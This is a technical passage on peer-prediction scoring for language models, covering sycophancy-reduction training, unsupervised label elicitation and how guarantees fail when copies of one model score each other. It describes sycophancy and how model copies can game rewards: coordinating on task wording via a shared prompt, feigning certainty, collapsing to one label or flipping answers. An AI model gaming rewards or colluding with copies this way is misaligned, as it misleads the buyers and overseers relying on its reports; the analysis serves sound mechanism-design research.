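In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) used Bayesian Truth Serum to train a model to reduce *sycophancy*, the tendency to adopt a user's stated opinion. They added a user's opinion to each true/false question and sampled 64 responses from that model. Each response contained an answer and a prediction of how many people would say "true". They scored the responses against one another and trained the model toward the higher-scoring ones.

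With SmolLM3-3B, the share of answers that changed when the user stated an opinion fell from 23% to 4% on 100 test questions. Accuracy rose from 80% to 93% when the user stated an opinion and fell by two percentage points when the user didn't. Rewarding correct answers directly gave a similar result, with 5% of answers changing. Fine-tuning on synthetic examples with known answers reduced the share to 1%, using about one-eightieth of the compute.

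The effect was weaker in other models. Under the same test conditions, sycophancy rose slightly in Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B, though Qwen3 had little sycophancy to reduce. It fell by 9 points in Phi-3-mini, but only after the researchers hand-picked a version from before the model's answers became the same with or without the user's opinion. They ran each configuration once.

Mytsyk and colleagues prove that a sycophantic answer earns less on average than an honest one when the group is large enough. Accurate predictions account for the sycophants, so their answer isn't surprisingly common. Until the predictions become accurate, a block of responses that follow the user can look surprisingly common and earn a reward, and sycophancy rose temporarily in four of the five runs where this could happen. When the researchers removed the prediction score, nothing kept the predictions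 accurate, and the model ended up giving one answer to everything.

The theorem treats a response as honest if it reports what the model itself tends to believe, so an honest response repeats the model's misconceptions. If all 64 responses give the same answer and predict this with certainty, each scores zero, whereas CA would give copies their maximum score for matching. But a score of zero is not a penalty, and when all rewards are identical, training has no basis for favoring one response over another. A group that reverses every answer also scores as high as an honest one. Mytsyk and colleagues rely on the model starting out mostly honest, so that moving toward full reversal would first lower its score.

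### Labels that predict one another

*Unsupervised elicitation* uses mutual predictability without any payment. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, start from a pretrained model, which has learned to continue text but not yet to follow instructions. They look for a set of labels, such as "true" or "false" for a list of claims, in which the model can infer each label from all the others. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization, scores a labelled set D by

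$$U(D)=\alpha\sum_i \log P\big(y_i\mid x_i,\ D\setminus(x_i,y_i)\big)-\text{(number of contradictions)},$$

where x_i is an example, y_i its label, and α a weight. A contradiction occurs when, for instance, two different answers to the same maths problem both have the label "true".

The formula subtracts no baseline, so it has the same weakness as output agreement: giving every example the same label makes each label easy to predict. The contradiction penalty discourages this, as penalty tasks do in a multi-task mechanism, because "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" can't both be true. Removing the penalty made only a moderate difference on questions about common misconceptions, but on comparisons of chatbot answers, it almost always made the method collapse to a single label.

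Finding the best set exactly is infeasible, so the method searches for a good one:

1. Give eight examples random labels.
2. Pick another example and choose the label that the model considers most likely, given the labels so far.
3. Resolve any contradictions by trying the consistent combinations and keeping the one with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if the total score rises. If it falls, keep it only with some probability, which shrinks as the search goes on.

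Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on its own labels and measured its accuracy on new examples.

| Task | Trained on its own labels | Trained on reference labels |
|---|---|---|
| Check maths solutions (Llama 3.1 8B) | 77.0% | 78.1%, correct labels |
| Spot common misconceptions (Llama 3.1 70B) | 90.9% | 92.0%, correct labels |
| Choose the better chatbot answer (Llama 3.1 70B) | 68.0% | 65.5%, crowd workers' labels |
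| Guess which of two blog posts a man wrote | 79.7% | 80.5%, correct labels |

People were right only 60% of the time on the last task, so the model's labels were better than theirs. Wen and colleagues also used the method to label 5,000 comparisons for a reward model based on Claude 4 Sonnet, then trained an assistant with that reward model. On average, this assistant scored as well as one trained with production-quality human labels when a reward model based on Claude 4 Opus judged both. It scored higher on chat and safety but lower on maths and coding.

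The method fails when the concept the buyer wants isn't prominent in the model. Wen and colleagues invented a preference for poems that mention the sun, and asked the model only which of two poems was better. The method did no better than guessing, because mentioning the sun isn't part of the model's idea of a good poem. A buyer who wants something unusual therefore has to describe it and check that the model has understood.

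*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) traces the method's information to pretraining. It treats this method, debate between models and repeated self-training as ways of maximising the joint probability of a model's answers under the pretrained model. The most coherent set of answers is then the one with the shortest description, given what the model learned in pretraining. The search uses no labels, but the pretraining data contain a great deal of human judgement.

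A widespread mistake in those data could therefore also be coherent. The result on common misconceptions is some evidence against this worry, because the 70B model's labels mostly separated true claims from popular false ones. But that benchmark is public, and Wen and colleagues can't rule out that the models saw it during pretraining, though they note that the Claude training data can't have leaked this way. Either way, because the labels all come from one model, their agreement isn't independent evidence that they are correct.

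### Do the theorems apply to models that aren't paid?

An incentive theorem describes agents who choose their reports to increase their pay, but a model that answers a benchmark question usually gains nothing from a higher score. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that, by their theory alone, the method should work only for models that are trained on it or that reason about how to raise their score. They argue that it may still work for ordinary models because training an undamaged Llama on the score barely changed the model.

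That is weak support, because the same thing would happen if the score provided little training signal, or if the model were already at a point where small changes don't raise its score, whether or not it was honest. A better reason is that part of the theory doesn't concern motives. The data-processing inequality holds for any reports, regardless of who produces them or why, so an accurate expert will give a degraded version of an answer no higher score on average than the original. For untrained models, the score therefore measures shared information, and a theorem about what reporters would gain by lying adds nothing to that measurement. Like CA, the score also counts shared mistakes.

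The incentive argument is more relevant to models that *are* trained on the score, but the theorem doesn't show that training reaches the honest equilibrium. When one model produces all the reports, training changes them all at once, not one at a time. Mytsyk and colleagues say explicitly that they prove only which answers score higher, not that training will make the model less sycophantic. Qiu and colleagues' theorem concerns average scores, but their training uses only the best and worst answers to each question.

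The most direct evidence comes from a comparison that Mytsyk and colleagues made between four payment rules, using the same model and questions.

| Rule used as the reward | Change in sycophancy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Bayesian Truth Serum | −19 |
| Peer Truth Serum | −15 |
| Robust Bayesian Truth Serum, with a fixed total payment | +0.2 |
| Robust Bayesian Truth Serum | +11 |

The rules rank in nearly the reverse of the order the theorems would suggest. The robust rule makes honesty a strict equilibrium in any group of three or more, while the original needs a large group and Peer Truth Serum has the weakest guarantee. The two rules that worked give higher scores to rarer answers. Mytsyk and colleagues suspect that the higher scores for rare answers, rather than the equilibrium property, reduced sycophancy, but they call this a conjecture because they tested only four rules on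 one dataset.

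## Which guarantees survive when many reporters run one model?

Training a model on peer-prediction scores often means scoring copies of the model against one another. Mytsyk and colleagues compared 64 responses from one model, and Qiu and colleagues used four clones of another model. Each peer-prediction theorem rests on assumptions that copies may break.

In the calculations below, independent reporters are right 80% of the time, as in the running example. Copies all give the same answer to a task. Unless stated otherwise, copies are right 70% of the time and say yes as often as no. In the table, "theorem" marks a result with a published proof, and "derived" marks a calculation from the published definitions.

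| Guarantee | Assumption that copies break | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting your own answer pays best under CA | none | holds | theorem |
| No coordinated strategy pays more | a report depends only on the reporter's signal | fails if the wording offers a better match | derived |
| Independent work pays more than a shortcut | peers don't share the shortcut | fails | derived |
| Pay follows accuracy | errors are independent | fails | derived |
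| Honest probabilities pay best | errors are independent | fails, and certainty pays best | derived |
| Honesty pays best when one reporter predicts another | every combination of signals is possible, and each reporter adds something new | depends on which roles the copies have | derived |
| Honesty is nearly optimal in a large crowd with differing priors | priors are independent draws | no guarantee | derived |

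### Honest answers still pay, but so can invented ones

CA is informed truthful regardless of why two signals are related. For two copies of one model, the Delta matrix has +0.25 on the diagonal and −0.25 elsewhere. Copies that honestly report the model's answer earn 0.50 from each other, and a copy with no other information cannot earn more.

But copies also see the text of the task, and the guarantee against coordination fails if they base their answers on its wording. Doing so doesn't always increase their payment. On yes/no questions, no pair can earn more than 0.50 under CA, so copies that always agree and say yes half the time already earn the maximum.

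The wording rule earns more than honesty when the model's honest answers are lopsided. Suppose the copies are moderating posts and flag 10% of them. Honesty then earns them only 0.18, because their answers on different posts would also often match. If they instead flag posts with an even number of letters, they earn 0.50. Strangers would have to coordinate on such a rule, but copies can get it from one instruction in a shared prompt.

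### Better evidence can lower a copy's pay

If everyone else submits the model's answer, a reporter whose independent work is right 80% of the time earns 0.12, compared with 0.50 for copying the model. Even a reporter who is always right would earn only 0.20, because the model is wrong on 30% of tasks.

Copies that work separately may also add less evidence than their number suggests. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* looks at agents that extract information from the same evidence. In *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026), σ² is the variance of the error that all the agents share because of the evidence, ν² is the variance of each agent's own reading error, and γ is the correlation between their reading errors. However many agents there are, the information they supply, measured as one over the variance of their average, can't exceed

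$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2+\gamma\nu^2}.$$

If σ² and ν² are both 1 and the reading errors are independent, any number of agents is worth at most two independent ones. With γ = 0.5, which might result from running one model, the limit falls to 1.33. Different prompts raise this limit only if they lower γ, and only different evidence can remove the limit imposed by σ². The paper also estimated γ from repeated extractions by a real language-model agent and concluded that the limit matters in practice.

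The link between pay and accuracy also depends on independent errors. If the three peers that a surrogate scoring rule relies on are copies of one model, the rule treats the model's answers as the truth. A copy then appears to be right every time, and a person who is right 80% of the time appears to be right 62% of the time.

*Spot Check Equivalence* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves that when a buyer pays workers by rank, the scoring rules whose scores best match the quality of each worker's reports also sustain a given effort at the lowest cost. The proof assumes that quality and scores are normally distributed and vary independently from worker to worker. Copies of one model all have the same quality, so there are no differences in quality for their scores to match.

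### Copies do best by claiming certainty

A copy can report its answer honestly and still gain by exaggerating its confidence. Under Kong and Schoenebeck's common ground mechanism, which pays the logarithm of the ratio K, two copies that honestly forecast 70% have K = 0.7 × 0.7 / 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.3 / 0.5 = 1.16 and earn 0.21 bits each. If one claims to be certain, K rises to 1.4 and both earn 0.49 bits. If both do, they earn 1 bit each. The multi-question version has the same flaw.

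The same problem affects predictors trained to maximise the mutual information between two sources. If both sources are copies of one model, they are independent given the model's output, so that output can take the place of the truth. The objective reaches its maximum of 1 bit when both predictors forecast the output with certainty, although the output matches the truth on only 70% of tasks.

### Which copies play which roles

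In *Two Strongly Truthful Mechanisms for Three Heterogeneous Agents Answering One Question*, when everyone is honest, the source's report improves the expert's prediction of the target, on average, by the conditional mutual information between source and target given what the expert already knows. How much copies earn therefore depends on which of these roles they take. In this table, all three reporters are right 80% of the time, and the expert knows which of them are copies.

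| Copies of one another | Average improvement in the prediction (bits) |
|---|---|
| none | 0.05 |
| source and target | 0.90 |
| source and expert | 0 |
| target and expert | 0 |
| all three | 0 |

If the source and target are copies of each other, the source's answer removes all of the expert's uncertainty about the target's, so the pair earns the maximum, about 18 times what independent reporters earn. If the source is instead a copy of the expert, the expert learns nothing new from its answer, and if the target is a copy of the expert, the expert already knows the target's answer.

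The theorem assumes that every combination of signals can occur, which is false for copies that always agree. It also assumes *second-order stochastic relevance*, meaning that any two of a reporter's signals must lead the expert to different predictions for at least one of the expert's own signals. A source identical to the expert violates this condition. If the source and target are identical, honesty is still strictly best, but the expert gives zero probability to a disagreement, so the logarithmic rule imposes an unlimited penalty if one occurs.

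Qiu and colleagues use separate models as experts, so copies among their reporters can be paired only as source and target, which is the arrangement that gives them the highest scores. Suppose four of ten reporters are copies, every reporter is right 80% of the time, and the expert knows how the reporters are related but has no answer of its own. Excluding the cases where a reporter is both source and target, a copy averages 0.40 bits and an independent reporter averages 0.10.

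The theorem for differing priors doesn't cover eight hundred copies of one model, because it needs a large crowd with independently drawn priors and the copies amount to one draw. It also needs a finite bound, I₀, on how strongly one answer can predict another. If copies always agree, one copy's "yes" makes another's "no" impossible, so no finite I₀ exists and no crowd is large enough. When the copies and all the experts share a single prior, the simpler theorem for shared beliefs may apply, but it guarantees only that honesty earns the highest expected payment according to those beliefs.

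### Two worlds with the same reports

No payment rule can fix all of these failures using only the reports. To see why, suppose each task involves two hidden yes/no facts, F and G, which match on 70% of tasks. People detect F correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors. Every copy of the model always reports G. The buyer's question is about F in one world and G in the other.

| | The question is about F | The question is about G |
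|---|---|---|
| Copies are right | 70% | 100% |
| People are right | 80% | 62% |
| Two people agree | 68% | 68% |
| A person and a copy agree | 62% | 62% |
| Two copies agree | 100% | 100% |

People and copies of one model could submit the same reports in two different worlds. In the first, people's errors are independent and the model makes mistakes. In the second, the model is always right and people share a misconception. A payment rule that uses only the reports, perhaps with some random draws of its own, must pay each reporter the same in both worlds. So it can't reward the people for being more accurate in the first world and the copies for being more accurate in the second.

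Methods that choose an answer have the same limit. F and G differ on 30% of tasks, and on each of those any chosen answer is wrong in one of the two worlds. The error rates in the two worlds therefore add up to at least 30%, even if the buyer knows the exact distribution of reports. A majority vote of five people is wrong on 6% of tasks in the first world and 32% in the second, while the model's answer is wrong on 30% and 0%.

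This argument is derived here, but Gao and colleagues published a closely related result. They show that a rule designed without knowing the signal distribution can't guarantee which of several shared signals it elicits. Their theorem is about which signal reporters prefer to submit, whereas the two worlds show that the problem remains even if reporters never change what they submit.

Zheng and colleagues represent a buyer's knowledge as the set of signal distributions the buyer considers possible. In those terms, outside information about copies is useful if it rules out one of the two worlds or identifies which reports to compare.

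### Pairing reporters across groups

A buyer who knows which reporters run which model can avoid comparing copies of the same model. If the reporters being compared make independent errors, this restores the reward for accuracy. Scored against a copy of a different 70% model with independent errors, a careful person earns 0.12 and a copy earns 0.08. Scored against a careful person, they earn 0.18 and 0.12, respectively. Careful work is therefore better however many peers copy, as long as the effort costs less than 0.04 per task.

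But a small correlation between two such models' errors removes this advantage. If that correlation is ρ, a reporter who copies one model earns 0.08 + 0.42ρ against a peer who copies the other. Against that peer, copying earns more than careful work once ρ exceeds about 0.10.

Measured correlations are much higher. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) compared models from four families on 50 yes/no forecasting questions. Errors had a correlation of 0.40 between different models and 0.68 between separate runs of the same model. A single agent was right about 70% of the time, the same as the model in the running example. With a correlation of 0.40, reporters who copy different models would earn about 0.25 when paired with each other, twice what a careful person earns when paired with either of them. Pairing only across models would raise the share of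 copying peers at which copying becomes worthwhile from 13.6% to about 32%, but would not remove this threshold.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) studied rough numerical estimates, such as those in Fermi problems. Errors had a correlation of 0.91 between two answers from the same model and 0.59 between answers from different models. The correlation was not clearly higher within a model family than across families, so pairing models from different developers would have helped little there. Mistakes in the answer key can create such correlations, but an audit flagged only 5.5% of the items, and removing them changed the models' average error per item by about 5%.

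The buyer can't find suitable groups from the reports alone, because both worlds produce the same reports, even though people's errors are independent in the first and shared in the second. CAHU's clusters don't help either, since they show how reports are related but not why. A buyer who runs all the agents knows which model each one uses, but a buyer who hires people through a platform has to trust what they say, and those who copy have a reason to lie.

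A sample of the model's answers is useful even when nobody knows which reporters copied the model. Conditioned CA pays copies nothing and pays two people 0.151. But it pays the same in both worlds, so it rewards good judgement in the first and a shared misconception in the second. The buyer can learn from the sample what the model would say, but not whether the model is right.

### What verified answers buy

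An auditor can use verified answers to distinguish the two worlds. If the model is right 70% of the time, the chance that it matches 13 verified answers in a row is under 1%. Checking one copy checks them all, so the audit doesn't need to be repeated for each reporter. Ranking individuals takes many more checks. If a reporter who is 80% accurate and a copier who is 70% accurate make independent errors, the gap between them reaches two standard deviations only after about 150 checked tasks.

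Checks can also change incentives directly. With the spot-check payment used earlier, careful work earns 0.30 on a checked task and copying earns 0.20. Under CA, if everyone else copies, they earn 0.12 and 0.50. If checked tasks carry a share w of the total weight in a reporter's pay, and effort is free, careful work pays more when

$$0.30w + 0.12(1-w) > 0.20w + 0.50(1-w).$$

This requires w above 0.38/0.48, or about 79%. If the buyer pays a fixed amount for unchecked tasks instead, the terms with (1 − w) cancel, and careful work pays more for any w above zero.

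The 79% figure is derived. In general, with a = 2p − 1 for a person of accuracy p and b = 2q − 1 for a model of accuracy q, the required weight is (1 − ab)/(1 − ab + a − b). It rises quickly as the model gets closer to the person's 80%:

| Model's accuracy | Weight that checked tasks need |
|---|---|
| 50% | 63% |
| 60% | 69% |
| 70% | 79% |
| 75% | 88% |
| 80% | 100% |

If the model is better than the person, no amount of checking makes independent work more rewarding than copying the model. Gao and colleagues point out that a buyer wouldn't want to encourage independent work when the low-effort signal is perfect. For the 70% model, the required weight also depends on how many peers copy. It is 62% if half of them do, 33% if a quarter do, and zero if fewer than 13.6% do.

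A buyer can give checks more weight without checking more tasks, by paying more for each one it checks. Xu and colleagues make this objection to the claim that peer prediction "makes things worse". Gao and colleagues hold the payment for a checked task fixed, but a buyer who raises it can make the share of tasks it must check as small as it likes.

The objection is right, but it doesn't make CA work when everyone copies. Suppose the buyer checks 5% of tasks and careful work costs 0.03 per task. Multiplying the payments on checked tasks by 6 is enough if the buyer pays a fixed amount for the rest, but the multiplier has to be about 78 if the buyer uses CA for the rest. With CA, honest reporters would earn an average of 1.34 per task instead of 0.09, not counting the fixed payment, and the noise on each checked task would be 13 times larger.

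Xu and colleagues give two more reasons why their results differ from those of Gao and colleagues. Gao and colleagues add up payments task by task and assume that reporters who make no effort all see the same signal, whereas Xu and colleagues pay by rank and simulate workers whose errors are independent. They measure a peer prediction rule by its *spot check equivalence*, the share of tasks that the buyer would have to check to motivate workers equally well. With 50 workers who each label 50 tasks and a target of 60% of full effort, the spot check equivalence was slightly under 50% for CA and above 60% for output agreement and Peer Truth Serum.

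These figures don't apply to copies of one model. Paying by rank doesn't help, because a careful reporter among copies has the lowest expected CA score and will usually rank last. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that signals that take little effort to get may still be a very strong critique of peer prediction. Their example is people who label chatbot answers and find it easier to judge whether an answer sounds authoritative than whether it is true.

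### Reporters that learn from their payments

Equilibrium theorems don't explain how reporters arrive at an equilibrium. *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* (Feng, Yu and Chen, 2022) studies two reporters who answer a sequence of yes/no tasks under CA and adjust their strategies based on what they earn. On each task, a reporter can report its signal honestly, flip it, or say yes or no regardless of the signal. It earns 1 for matching the peer's current report and loses 1 for matching the peer's previous report.

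They first prove that *no-regret* learning doesn't guarantee honesty. A learner has no regret if, in the long run, always using any one of the four options would not have earned more per task. For any rule that looks at a fixed number of recent reports, there are two no-regret learners who never settle on honesty, because they ignore their signals and follow a sequence of answers fixed in advance. Two people would have to agree on that sequence, but copies running the same code could produce it without communicating.

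Their positive theorem covers learners who choose among options based only on what each would have earned so far, and who nearly always choose an option once it is far ahead. With probability 1, both reporters end up honest or both end up flipping every answer. Fixed answers lose out because their earnings can't accumulate. Someone who always says yes gains a point when the peer switches to yes and loses it when the peer switches back, so the total stays between −1 and 1. Honesty and flipping can earn large totals, and once the same option leads for both reporters, each one's choice of it increases its lead for the other.

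For copies, this theorem supports only the first guarantee in the table. The reporters learn to submit the model's answer, right or wrong, because the four options include neither doing independent work nor using the wording of the task. The proof also requires every pair of signals to have some chance of occurring, so it doesn't cover copies that always agree. And it requires both kinds of agreement to be more common than either kind of disagreement. The rare-violation example from the start of the discussion doesn't meet this condition even for independent reporters, because both see a violation on 10% of posts, while the first sees one and the second doesn't on 16%.

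The learners must also make their choices independently. If one set of weights produces both reports and always picks the same option for both, the copies earn 0.50 whether they report honestly or flip every answer. Only the starting point then determines whether training leads to honest reporting or flipping.

Feng and colleagues later corrected their 2022 paper, whose theorem needed a further condition on how quickly learners stop exploring. Without it, the probability of choosing the common option still approaches 1, but the learners may keep trying others occasionally. The simulations used signals that don't satisfy the theorem's assumptions, and their measure of convergence also counted pairs that settled on a fixed answer. The corrected version therefore presents the simulations as illustrations, not as a test of the theorem.
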